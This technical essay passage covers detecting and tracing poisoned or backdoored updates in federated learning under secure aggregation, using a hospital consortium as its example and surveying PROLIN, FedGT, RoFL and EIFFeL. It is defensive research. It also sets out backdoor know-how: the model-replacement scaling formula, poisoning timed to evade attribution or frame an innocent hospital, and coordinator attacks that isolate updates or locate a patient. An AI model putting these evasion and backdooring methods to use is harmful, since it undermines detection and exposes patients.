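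Secure aggregation hides who sent a poisoned update but does not limit the update's effect, because it adds up whatever it receives. By contrast, a tight guarantee of differential privacy for whole hospitals prevents a single hospital from reliably planting a backdoor. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that their SecAgg protocol does not check whether an update lies within any bounds, and that a participant who doubles its real values may be hard to detect. They also leave it to future work to identify participants who sabotage the protocol itself, because assigning blame for that "is subtle".

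*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* pointed out in 2018 that secure aggregation makes its attack, called model replacement, easier because the coordinator can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a participant. The attacker trains a complete model X that contains the backdoor and otherwise works normally. If the coordinator averages m updates and multiplies the average by a step size α, the attacker sends (m/α)(X − w_t), where w_t is the current shared model. Averaging and multiplying by α cancel the factor m/α, so the next shared model is close to X if the honest updates are small, as they tend to be late in training.

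In the experiments, one attacker taking part in one round was enough to give the shared model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who compromised eight of them achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while one who only altered training data needed 400 for the same result. An update inflated this much could make the sum unusually large, so the coordinator might notice that something was wrong with the round but would not know whom to exclude.

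### What changing participation reveals

FLForensics computes its influence score as the dot product of an update and a gradient that the coordinator can compute from w_t. The dot product is linear, so the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their scores. If the coordinator saved the sums and the intermediate models, an investigator who has the slide with the speck can compute the hospitals' exact total score for each round. FLForensics normally scales every update to length 1, but she has to skip this step because it requires the individual updates. As a result, a poisoner that inflates its update also inflates its score.

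She usually also knows who took part, since the coordinator needs that list to remove the right masks. Suppose three hospitals train in pairs and each hospital's score is the same every time.

| Round | Hospitals | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

The totals add up to 22. Each hospital appears twice, so the three scores add up to 11. Hospitals 2 and 3 together account for 2, which leaves 9 for Hospital 1. The other two scored 1 each. Combining the three rounds therefore identifies Hospital 1, which no single round did.

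In general, let A be a table with a row for each round and a column for each hospital, containing 1 where the hospital took part and 0 where it did not. Let x be the list of unknown scores and b the list of totals. Then

b = Ax, which in this case is (10, 10, 2) = [1 1 0; 1 0 1; 0 1 1] (9, 1, 1).

The equation has a single solution if A has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If Hospitals 1 and 2 always took part together, their columns would be identical, and the investigator could move points from one hospital to the other without changing any total. Full column rank also requires at least as many rounds as hospitals, because a table can't have more independent columns than rows.

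The worst case is a consortium in which every member takes part in every round, which is how twenty hospitals with reliable computers would normally train. With three hospitals, every row of A is then (1, 1, 1), so A has rank 1. The investigator learns only that the scores add up to 11, which is consistent with a score of 9 for any of the three. More rounds would not help, because each yields the same equation. Two hospitals could even swap their updates in every round without changing any of the sums or intermediate models.

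An outage can break this symmetry. If the total is 28 in most rounds and 19 in a round that Hospital 7 missed, then Hospital 7's score is 9. Once nineteen of the twenty hospitals have each been the only one absent from a round, A has full column rank.

In reality, scores vary from round to round, so the investigator has to average over many rounds. Suppose each hospital's score varies independently around its own average, by a similar amount for every hospital. Suppose also that m of N hospitals take part each time and that every pair trains together equally often. To estimate one hospital's average as precisely as she could from the individual updates, the investigator needs

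(mN − 2m + 1)/(N − m)

times as many rounds. The table gives this factor for twenty hospitals (own arithmetic).

| Hospitals per round | Rounds needed, relative to seeing every update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 19 | 343 |
| 20 | no number is enough |

Small groups are therefore much better for tracing but worse for privacy, because the coordinator sees sums of only a few updates. The consortium could also design the groups to help an investigator trace updates, instead of picking them at random.

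### Recovering whole updates

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation to recover each participant's entire update. It presents this as an attack on privacy by a dishonest coordinator. The coordinator knows only how often each participant took part in each block of rounds, say three times in rounds 1 to 5, and doesn't have the participation record. Operators collect statistics like this to monitor their systems.

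The attack first reconstructs the record. If participants send the same update every time, the round-by-round totals for any one parameter are a weighted sum of the columns of A. With more rounds than participants, very few lists of zeros and ones fit the totals for every parameter, and the known counts rule out most of those that do. A standard optimisation program searches for each participant's column, and ordinary least squares then gives the updates.

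In a simulation with 1,024 participants, a tenth of whom took part in each round, Lam and colleagues recovered the whole record from 2,048 rounds and none of it from 1,024 rounds. The attack needed more rounds when the groups were larger or the counts were coarser.

With real training, the attack worked well mainly when the coordinator cheated by sending out the same model every round, which keeps each participant's updates similar. In those tests, with 100 participants and 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, it recovered the full record in most settings. Lam and colleagues also tested the attack while the model learned normally. When participants held 64 images each and trained in batches of eight, it recovered the full record if they went through their images once or twice per round, 30% of it if they went through them four times, and none of it if they went through them eight or more times. With a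 learning rate ten times higher, the attack usually failed.

A consortium coordinator that has kept the record can skip the hardest step. But honest updates change as the model learns, so least squares gives only a rough estimate of each hospital's average update. The noise from differential privacy would make that estimate less accurate.

### Recovering one score per contributor

An investigator doesn't need a hospital's whole update if a single number is enough to tell whether the hospital is poisoning the model. Kerkouche and colleagues built their method, PROLIN, on this idea. The method assumes that the coordinator has the participation record, the sums, the intermediate models and a small data set of its own.

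1. For each round, the coordinator uses its own data to compute some honest updates and some malicious ones, produced with the attack it wants to detect. It trains a logistic regression to tell them apart. This gives a list of weights, one per parameter, and the dot product of the weights with an update is that update's score.
2. On examples it set aside, the coordinator measures how honest and malicious scores are distributed in that round. Both distributions are roughly bell curves.
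3. It applies the weights to the sum of the real updates, which gives the total score b_t for round t. It then estimates each contributor's average score x_i by ridge regression, choosing the values that minimise Σ_t v_t (b_t − Σ_i A_ti x_i)² + λ Σ_i x_i². The factor v_t gives more influence to rounds in which the detector works well.
4. Finally, it searches for the most likely set of culprits, together with individual scores for every round. These scores should fit the distributions from step 2, add up to the observed totals and average out to the estimates from step 3.

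The λ term makes this a ridge regression. It penalises large estimates, which prevents small fluctuations from producing huge scores of opposite sign for contributors who often train together. In the three-hospital example, setting every v_t and λ to 1 would change the estimates from 9, 1 and 1 to 5.6, 1.6 and 1.6 (own arithmetic). They are less accurate here because the totals had no fluctuations to suppress, but Hospital 1 still stands out.

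For step 4, let f⁺ and f⁻ be the bell curves for malicious and honest scores, and let X_ti be contributor i's unknown score in round t. The variable τ_i is 1 if contributor i is malicious and 0 otherwise. PROLIN looks for the values of τ and X that maximise

Σ_i log(τ_i Π_t f⁺_t(X_ti) + (1 − τ_i) Π_t f⁻_t(X_ti)).

Checking every possible set of culprits would take too long, so the method lets each τ_i take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the solution step by step.

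Using one score instead of the whole update reduces the error. The CIFAR-10 model had 62,006 parameters, so recovering whole updates takes 62,006 separate regressions, and their errors can accumulate when the detector combines the results.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested PROLIN with 50 contributors, five of them malicious. Ten contributors took part in each of 300 rounds, so each took part about 60 times. By the formula above, hiding the individual updates here multiplies the number of rounds needed by about 12 (own arithmetic). The malicious contributors used one of two attacks. In gradient inversion, they computed an honest update and sent its negative. In gradient ascent, they trained the model to increase its errors.

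The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. PROLIN's worst score was 69% across both attacks and a third task, which was to find contributors who hold a particular record. A method based on Lam and colleagues' work, which recovers whole updates, had a worst score of 56%. A method that identified four of five culprits and flagged three innocent contributors would have an F1 score of 67%. That might be accurate enough to draw up a shortlist of suspects, but not to justify expelling a hospital from a consortium.

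PROLIN needed roughly two rounds per contributor to reach stable results, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that any method needs at least one round per contributor. If twenty hospitals took turns participating, PROLIN would need about 40 rounds, a small part of a normal run.

When the number of malicious contributors stayed at five, scores fell as groups grew. The method that recovers whole updates scored 100% on gradient ascent with 50 contributors, 69% with 100 and 21% with 200. PROLIN's scores fell by less. Too few rounds may explain part of the drop. If these runs also lasted 300 rounds, there were six rounds per contributor in the smallest group and only one and a half in the largest.

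PROLIN did not always beat recovering whole updates. In one gradient-ascent test on CIFAR-10, it reached 76%, compared with 100% for recovering whole updates. The search in step 4 also added little in most of the poisoning tests, where ridge regression with a simple threshold did about as well. The search helped more with finding individual records, where the two bell curves overlap.

### Where this leaves a backdoor

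These tests differ from the hospital case in two ways. Both attacks only make the model worse overall, a kind of attack that FLForensics cannot trace, and Kerkouche and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. They also divided the training images randomly and equally among contributors, so the honest contributors' data was much more alike than data from real hospitals.

PROLIN's detector recognises only the attack it was trained on, so the coordinator wouldn't know what to train it for until someone had found the trigger. Once the trigger is known, an investigator could try using the influence score instead, as in the example with three hospitals. The comparison score s′, which FLForensics uses to clear hospitals with many normal slides, adds up in the same way. Whether this would work on a real backdoor is an open question.

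A poisoner can also exploit the assumption that its score stays about the same from round to round. Suppose Hospital 1 sends a poisoned update in round 1 and an honest one in round 2. The totals become 10, 2 and 2, and solving the equations gives scores of 5 for Hospital 1, 5 for Hospital 2 and −3 for Hospital 3. Hospital 2, which is honest, now looks as suspicious as Hospital 1. Kerkouche and colleagues acknowledge that irregular poisoning can evade detection, but argue that it makes the attack less effective. This holds for the attacks they tested, which do damage only while they continue, but a backdoor planted by model replacement can take a single round and last for many more.

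After a single poisoned round, the investigator can at best identify that round. If ten of twenty hospitals took part, she has ten suspects. Each further poisoned round narrows the list, since a lone poisoner must have taken part in all of them. If ten hospitals are picked at random each round, about two innocent hospitals would on average remain on the list after three poisoned rounds and 0.1 after seven (own arithmetic). This method works even if the score varies, as long as she can recognise the poisoned rounds.

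Even then, a careful poisoner can keep an innocent hospital under suspicion. In SecAgg, participants receive a list of the others in the round before they send their masked updates. Hospital 7 could therefore poison only when Hospital 12 is also present, which would be in 47% of the rounds Hospital 7 joins (own arithmetic). Jia and colleagues found that poisoning in about half the rounds kept most of a backdoor's strength. The sums would be the same if Hospital 12 were the culprit and poisoned only alongside Hospital 7, so no analysis of them could show which hospital was responsible. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that participants are selected using public randomness, which could let the poisoner plan further ahead.

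### The same calculation finds patients

A coordinator can use PROLIN to look for a patient instead of a poisoner by changing only the examples in step 1. It computes some updates from data that include a given record and some from data that don't, and the remaining steps estimate which contributors hold that record. In one test, this reached an F1 score of 79% after 120 rounds. In a hospital consortium, a coordinator with a copy of somebody's scan could find out this way where that person was treated. The hospitals couldn't detect the search, because the calculation needs only saved files.

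Larger data sets weaken this attack because a single record has less effect on the update. They had less effect on the detection of gradient inversion and ascent, which change the whole update. With thousands of slides per hospital, tracing a poisoner who uses those methods could therefore stay feasible even when finding a single patient is difficult. However, a backdoor planted with a handful of altered slides may be closer to the single-patient case, and so harder to trace.

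Recovering whole updates exposes even more. Lam and colleagues reconstructed training images from them, in a test where each participant held one image. The best reconstruction had a signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 36.5 decibels when they could isolate a participant's update and 6.1 decibels when they had only the sum for 32 participants.

None of this breaks the protocol's guarantee. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that the usual guarantee covers one round at a time and does not extend to attacks that combine rounds, so it treats the choice of participants as part of the privacy protection. For example, if the coordinator always selected Hospitals 1 and 2 together, neither it nor an investigator could separate their updates. Recent protocols still offer the basic guarantee. *DisAgg* (2026) ensures that the server and a limited number of colluding participants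 learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest updates, and it selects participants at random in each iteration.

A coordinator willing to cheat can isolate one participant's update. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, describes an attack in which the coordinator sends a working model to a single target and a disabled model to everybody else. The others return updates of zero, so the sum is the target's update. An investigator could use this attack on a suspect, but only in future rounds, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that participants can detect or prevent such manipulation.

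*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes another attack by a dishonest server. Given enough rounds, the server could extract all the training data despite secure aggregation, though not necessarily link them to a particular participant. An investigator might therefore recover a poisoned slide without learning which hospital supplied it.

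## Can contributors be grouped so that tracing works and updates stay hidden?

If every hospital takes part in every round, a single secure sum per round can't show who poisoned the model, and an investigator has to rely on outages to vary who takes part. The consortium can do better by choosing groups in advance. Each group runs secure aggregation among its own members, and the coordinator checks each group's sum for poison.

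Suppose the twenty hospitals are arranged in a grid with four rows and five columns. In one round each row is a group, so the coordinator gets four sums of five updates. In the next round each column is a group, so it gets five sums of four. If one hospital sends poisoned updates in both rounds and every check is correct, one row and one column test positive, and the culprit is the hospital where they cross. The coordinator runs nine checks instead of twenty and never sees an individual update. Training continues as usual because the sums in each round add up to the total for all twenty hospitals.

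This technique, called group testing, goes back to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman. A typical use is finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. It works best when culprits are rare, because one negative result clears a whole group. If two hospitals in different rows and columns submit poisoned updates, two rows and two columns test positive. These cross at four hospitals, so two innocent hospitals also come under suspicion.

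### How FedGT narrows down the suspects

The method in *FedGT* needs only one round, because its groups overlap.

1. The coordinator writes the groups as a matrix A, with a row for each group and a column for each contributor. An entry is 1 if the contributor belongs to the group and 0 if not.
2. In the test round, each group runs secure aggregation, which gives the coordinator one combined model per group.
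3. The coordinator tests each combined model for signs of a malicious contributor.
4. A decoder uses the results to work out how likely each contributor is to be malicious.
5. The coordinator drops the contributors it has flagged and trains on a secure sum of the rest.

The paper's small example has five contributors and two groups. The rows are 11010 and 01101, so group 1 contains contributors 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains contributors 2, 3 and 5. The table shows what can be inferred about a single culprit if the tests are correct (own working).

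| Culprit | Group 1 | Group 2 | Cleared | Still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | positive | negative | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 2 | positive | positive | nobody | everybody |
| 3 or 5 | negative | positive | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Contributors 1 and 4 belong to the same groups, so these tests can't separate them. If contributor 2 alone is poisoning, both groups test positive, just as they would if 1 and 3 were poisoning together.

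The decoder considers every possible set of culprits. If t is the list of test results and d is a set of culprits, then

Pr[i is malicious, given t] = Σ_{d containing i} Pr[t | d] · Pr[d] / Σ_d Pr[t | d] · Pr[d].

By default, FedGT assumes that each test is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose each contributor also has a 20% prior probability of being malicious. If only group 1 tests positive, that probability rises to 49% each for contributors 1 and 4, and falls to 5% for contributor 2 and about 2% each for contributors 3 and 5. If both groups test positive, it rises to 62% for contributor 2, which could have caused both results alone, and to 32% for each of the others (own arithmetic).

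FedGT has two rules for deciding whom to flag from these probabilities. The threshold rule flags everyone above a cut-off, which balances missed malicious contributors against false alarms. The counting rule estimates the number of malicious contributors from the number of negative groups, then flags that many of the contributors most likely to be malicious. The exact decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it suits consortia of fewer than 50 members but not thousands of phones.

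### How well the sums hide an update

A curious coordinator can add and subtract group sums to try to isolate one contributor. In the small example, if it multiplies the first sum by a and the second by b, the five updates appear in the result with weights

(a, a + b, b, a, b).

The set of all such lists is the row span of A. Let r be the smallest number of non-zero entries in any of these lists, excluding the list of zeros. If exactly one of a and b is zero, three updates remain. If neither is zero, the updates from contributors 1, 3, 4 and 5 all remain, which makes at least four. Therefore r = 3.

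Proposition 1 of *FedGT* states that the method gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r contributors, because any combination of group sums contains either no updates or at least r of them. The value of r ranges from 1, when each contributor is in a separate group and the coordinator sees every update, to n, when all n contributors are in a single group and tracing within the round is impossible. The hospitals' grid has r = 4, even if every hospital sends the same update in both rounds (own working).

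The proposition assumes that nobody helps the coordinator. If two members of a group of three gave the coordinator their updates, it could subtract them from the sum to get the third member's update.

Tracing several culprits, or allowing for wrong test results, takes more groups, which conflicts with privacy. With k independent sums, the coordinator can weight and combine them to cancel any k − 1 contributors' updates, so r is at most n − k + 1. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) illustrates the method with five contributors in three overlapping groups: 1, 3 and 4; 2, 4 and 5; and 1, 4 and 5. Each contributor belongs to a different combination of groups, so three correct tests identify any lone culprit. But subtracting the third group's sum from the first leaves only contributor 3's update minus contributor 5's, so r falls to 2 (own working).

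The conflict can be mild if there is only one culprit and the tests are perfect. Suppose the twenty hospitals are numbered in binary, from 00001 to 10100, and there are five groups, one for each digit. Each group contains the hospitals with a 1 in that position. If Hospital 7 (00111) poisons its update, the last three groups test positive and the results give its number. Here r is 5, better than in the grid. But if Hospital 8 (01000) also poisons its update, or the second group gives a false alarm, the results are 01111 and point to the innocent Hospital 15 (own working).

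FedGT therefore borrows its matrices from error-correcting codes, which can recover a message even when some digits are wrong. Given the required r, a search algorithm looks through published codes for the matrix that can handle the most culprits. If every group tests positive, nobody is cleared, so the search limits the probability of this, to 20% in the experiments. The small matrix just meets that limit for one culprit, since only one of the five contributors, contributor 2, belongs to both groups. With two culprits, eight of the ten possible pairs would make both groups positive (own working).

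### The sum that comes after the test

The value of r accounts only for the group sums, but the coordinator also receives a sum from the contributors it has cleared. Suppose group 1 tests positive and the counting version estimates one culprit. Contributors 1 and 4 look equally suspicious, and the coordinator flags only contributor 1. The next sum then covers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting group 2's sum, which covers 2, 3 and 5, reveals contributor 4's update. If the coordinator flags both suspects instead, the next sum is the same as group 2's, which it already has.

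Negative tests can also reveal a contributor's update. If both groups test negative, the next sum covers all five contributors. The coordinator can then add the two group sums, which both include contributor 2, and subtract the total to get contributor 2's update (own working).

These subtractions are exact only if the contributors reuse their updates from the test round. FedGT appears to reuse them, because in two of the experiments the attack's success drops in the same round as the test. If contributors compute new updates first, the coordinator gets only an approximation, which is better late in training, when the model changes little between rounds. A consortium could avoid exact leaks by adding the later sum to the matrix as another row and recalculating r for every possible result before it starts.

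### What the experiments found

The main experiments had fifteen contributors, up to five of them malicious, and all took part in every round. The matrix had eight groups of four, with r = 4, and the search rated it for up to five culprits. The coordinator ran the group test only once, in the first round for MNIST (handwritten digits) and in the fifth for CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019 (photographs of skin lesions). Contributors had equal, random shares of the first two data sets. The researchers split the skin images by the imaging system that had taken them, so the data differed quite a lot from one contributor to another.

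The malicious contributors changed labels before training, from 1 to 7, from horse to deer, or from melanoma to mole. The coordinator used 100 correctly labelled examples to measure how often each group's model recognised the attacked class. It also summarised the parameters related to that class in one number. It then clustered the groups on these two values, treated the most accurate cluster as clean and marked every other group positive.

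For comparison, the researchers used a method by Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui that replaces the average update with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It works with secure aggregation and reduces the influence of outliers, but it can't identify any contributor. The table shows how often the final model gave the attacker's label to images of the attacked class.

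| Data | Culprits | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, counting | FedGT, threshold | Culprits known and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| ISIC2019 | 0 | 25.9% | 21.7% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 25.0% |
| ISIC2019 | 1 | 25.4% | 23.3% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
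| ISIC2019 | 3 | 30.5% | 29.3% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| ISIC2019 | 5 | 38.7% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 20.0% |

The attack was weak on MNIST, where five culprits made the model misread 3.15% of ones as sevens. The rate was 0.07% under the threshold version, 0.17% under the geometric median and 1.53% under the counting version.

The threshold version stopped the attacks well but made the model less accurate. With five culprits, the model's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without any defence. On the skin images, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 54.9%, compared with 60.3%. The counting version gave higher accuracy than no defence in both cases.

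The geometric median worked better than FedGT when malicious contributors shifted every label by one to reduce the model's overall accuracy. With five malicious contributors on CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at 78.5%, compared with 76.8% and 71.7% for the two versions of FedGT and 49.1% without a defence. In a larger test with thirty contributors, six of them malicious, twelve groups of six gave r = 6. The threshold version of FedGT came close to the result with all malicious contributors removed.

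The group test doubled the cost of secure aggregation for one round, while the geometric median tripled it in every round.

### How many innocent contributors it flagged

On the skin images, FedGT sometimes did better than removing exactly the culprits. It seems to have excluded honest contributors whose unusual data pushed the model towards "mole". This apparently happened even in the single run where everybody was honest, since both versions cut the error rate from about 26% to 16%. For this data set, the researchers had turned off the check for whether all groups belong in one cluster, so the test could easily give positive results for some groups when nothing was wrong. Excluding a hospital with unusual data may help the model, but it doesn't show that the hospital poisoned anything.

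In the targeted attacks, the group tests were wrong 5.4% of the time on MNIST, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on the skin images. *FedGT* also gives an error score for the final accusations, which is the average of the missed-culprit and false-alarm rates. Across the three data sets, this score was between 8.1% and 8.8% for the counting version and 10.5%, 13.8% and 19.8% for the threshold version.

These figures make FedGT look more accurate than it is, because the paper defines both rates as shares of all fifteen contributors. At 8.8%, the method misclassified between two and three contributors per run on average, and at 19.8%, about six. With three culprits, a coordinator that accused nobody would score 10% (own arithmetic). So FedGT can remove enough poison to protect a model but is too unreliable to justify an accusation.

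### Testing in more than one round

Xhemrishi and colleagues, who include two of FedGT's creators, repeated the group test over twenty rounds. They also tried a scoring method from Pejó, Tótth and Biczók's *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2020). If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants gain a point and the previous round's participants lose one. Participants also lose a point if their round makes the model worse. Xhemrishi and colleagues adapted this method to compare groups within a round as well as between rounds.

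The attack shifted every label by one. The table shows F1 scores for fifteen contributors. The one-round figures come from the best round.

| Data | Culprits | FedGT, one round | FedGT, repeated | Group comparison, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 5 | 58% | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, different data | 1 | 30% | 42% | 72% |
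| CIFAR-10, different data | 5 | 44% | 50% | 84% |
| ISIC2019 | 1 | 40% | 90% | 88% |
| ISIC2019 | 5 | 44% | 61% | 91% |

The repeated tests did best when contributors had similar data, scoring at least 96%. Even the best method was far from reliable when there was one culprit and contributors had very different data, which is the setting closest to the hospital case.

Repeating the test with the same groups brought no improvement, so the groups had to change between rounds, which weakens privacy. Late in training, a contributor's models from neighbouring rounds are nearly identical, so the coordinator can combine the sums from both rounds almost as if they came from one larger matrix. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to design groups that preserve privacy across rounds.

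*SMTFL* (2025) also changes the groups. It gives all three members of a group the same score, adds up each contributor's scores over time and removes anyone whose total falls below a threshold. Because an honest member can lose points due to a malicious partner, the method can split the three between different groups in later rounds. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) continues the work on scoring individual contributors under secure aggregation.

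### A backdoor found after training

FedGT's experiments used attacks that make the model get a whole class wrong more often, so they show up on ordinary images. A backdoor that reacts only to a white speck would barely change the model's results on the coordinator's 100 clean examples, so this group test would probably miss it. But FedGT works with any test. Once the pathologist has found the slide with the speck, an investigator can calculate each group's influence score from its sum and the model w_t, and then run the decoder on the scores.

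This is possible only if the coordinator saved the group sums and models from rounds in which the hospital was poisoning. One test round may not be enough, because a hospital that controls its own updates could behave honestly in that round, especially if the consortium publishes the schedule. FedGT assumes that the culprit altered its data before training and then followed the protocol, so the poison is present in every round. The published version includes an attacker that changes its labels as training goes on, but that attacker also poisons in every round. Forming groups in every round would leave no round untested, but it would also give the coordinator more sums to combine.

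As with PROLIN, a coordinator could use the groups to look for a patient instead of a poisoner, even if r is high. If it could tell from a sum whether a particular scan was in the training data, it could use the grid to find the patient's hospital in nine checks. *On Subset Retrieval and Group Testing Problems with Differential Privacy Constraints* (2025) considers the medical version of this problem, where a laboratory must not learn whether any one person is infected. Exact test results can't satisfy differential privacy, so the tests need noise. Whether that noise would also hide a poisoner depends, as before, on the privacy unit.

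## What can be checked about an update that nobody may see?

Group tests look for a poisoner whose update is already in a sum. The coordinator could instead require each hospital to prove that its update has some property before adding it to the sum, and exclude any update without a valid proof. If such proofs kept all poison out, tracing would be unnecessary. Most existing systems check the update's length, which stops a hospital from multiplying its update by 20. A length check also supports differential privacy when hospitals clip their own updates, because differential privacy's limits on a poisoner fail if nobody verifies the clipping.

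### How a hospital proves the length of a hidden update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds length checks to secure aggregation. It uses commitments, which are values that fix a number without revealing it. To commit to a number w, a hospital picks a random number r and publishes g^w · h^r, where g and h are public and the multiplication wraps around at a fixed limit.

Suppose the limit is 23, g is 2 and h is 3. Hospital 1 commits to w = 3 with r = 5. It computes 2³ · 3⁵ = 1,944, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 12. Every other w from 0 to 10 also gives 12 for some value of r, so nobody can tell from the 12 which w the hospital chose. To claim a different w later, the hospital would have to know which power of 2 leaves the remainder 3. That is easy to find here (it is 2⁸), but the search is infeasible in the groups that real systems use.

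Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If Hospital 2 commits to 4 with r = 2, it publishes 6. The product 12 · 6 leaves the remainder 3, which is the commitment to 3 + 4 = 7 with r = 5 + 2 = 7. The coordinator can therefore check a sum against the individual commitments without opening any of them.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden number has some property and reveals nothing else about it. The simplest one shows only that Hospital 1 knows the number it committed to.

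1. Hospital 1 picks two more random numbers, say 7 and 1, and publishes the remainder of 2⁷ · 3¹, which is 16.
2. It receives a random challenge, say 2.
3. It answers with 7 + 2·3 = 13 and 1 + 2·5 = 11. Powers of 2 and 3 repeat after 11 steps here, so it can send these as 2 and 0.
4. Anyone can check that 2² · 3⁰ and 16 · 12² leave the same remainder, 4.

The random 7 and 1 hide the 3 and the 5. A hospital that did not know the contents could answer only a challenge it had prepared for in advance. In practice, the hospital derives the challenge from its own published values with a hash function, which scrambles them unpredictably. It can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

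RoFL combines such proofs to limit the length of an update.

1. The coordinator announces a maximum length B.
2. The hospital rounds each parameter of its update to a whole number and commits to it. The random numbers r also serve as the masks of secure aggregation, so they cancel in the sum.
3. The hospital commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares are correct.
4. It proves that every parameter lies in a small range and that the squares add up to less than B².
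5. The coordinator checks the proofs and combines the commitments to get the sum of the updates.

The range check in step 4 is necessary because the numbers wrap around. If they wrap at 100, for example, a parameter of 10 has a square of 0, so without the check a large update could appear to have zero length.

If Hospital 7's proof fails, the coordinator discards its update and flags Hospital 7 as corrupt. The coordinator knows which hospital sent the message, but learns nothing about the update except that the proof was invalid. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests that contributors sign their commitments before publishing them. A hospital could then hardly deny having sent its commitment, and the consortium might require the hospital to open it after an incident.

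### When a failed check names somebody

A hospital can also sabotage a round by using masks that don't cancel. RoFL checks only whether all the masks cancel together, so if they don't, the coordinator abandons the round without learning who was responsible. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a proof that both hospitals in each pair used the same shared mask, which identifies an inconsistent contributor.

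RoFL can identify the sender of an overlong update, but it cannot then finish the round. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL* that RoFL's masks cancel only if every update is included. A saboteur could therefore stop training by repeatedly sending invalid updates. A group of twenty hospitals could expel the culprit after the first failure, but in an open system of phones the culprit could keep returning under new accounts.

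EIFFeL avoids this by making the contributors check each other. Each splits its update and proof into shares and gives one share to every other contributor. The others compute short summaries from their shares, and the coordinator combines these to check the proof. It then publishes a list of rejected contributors and adds up only the remaining updates. With twenty hospitals, the system tolerates up to five dishonest ones, and no five can reconstruct an update from their shares.

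Because the list is published, a hospital that the coordinator wrongly rejects can point to the public record of the check, and the other hospitals then stop the protocol. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that an honest contributor with a valid update always passes, while an invalid update passes with a probability on the order of 10⁻¹² in their experiments. No statistical tracing method comes close to these error rates. However, they apply only to whether an update met the stated rule, and a hospital can break that rule because of a software fault.

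EIFFeL's proofs come from Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017. In Prio, two or more servers check the inputs. The inputs stay private if at least one server is honest, but the check is reliable only if all of them are. A consortium would have to find a second organisation to run a server, and Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set up such arrangements.

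*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduces the amount of data that contributors send by committing to the whole update in 256 bits, whereas RoFL needs a commitment for every parameter. The ACORN-detect version stops the round when it finds a violation. The ACORN-robust version also has neighbouring contributors commit to their shared masks, and removes contributors who cheat over several rounds of messages.

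*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) gets the same result in three rounds of messages, while ACORN-robust needs nine to thirteen for 1,000 contributors. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to protect updates from a coordinator that breaks the protocol, but *Armadillo* argues that nobody has proved this for the versions with length checks. Armadillo itself assumes a coordinator that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

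*Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) describes a system in which contributors prove that they ran a test for backdoors. The table compares the systems, although their overheads were measured on different machines and models.

| System | What the contributor proves | Whom it must trust for privacy | When a check fails | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
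| Prio | Any public rule | One of two or more servers | Servers reject the input | About 1,000 times faster than a general-purpose proof |
| RoFL | Length or largest parameter | Disputed | Sender identified, round restarts | 157 seconds and 75 MB for 262,000 parameters |
| EIFFeL | Any public rule | More than two thirds of contributors | Sender left out | 20.5 seconds and 132 MB for 10,000 parameters, 100 contributors |
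| ACORN-detect | Length or largest parameter | Disputed | Round stops | Under 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters |
| ACORN-robust | Length or largest parameter | Coordinator follows the protocol | Sender left out | 1.35 MB for 262,000 parameters, 1,000 contributors |
| Armadillo | Length or largest parameter | Coordinator follows the protocol | Sender left out | About 1.6 times ACORN-robust's computing per contributor |
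| Nguyen and Thai | That a backdoor test passed | Coordinator follows the protocol | Update left out | About 7 minutes for a three-layer digit model |

These computing times are manageable for small models. If they grow in proportion to the number of parameters, each hospital would need about a week of computing per round for a billion-parameter model with RoFL, and up to four days with ACORN-detect (own arithmetic).

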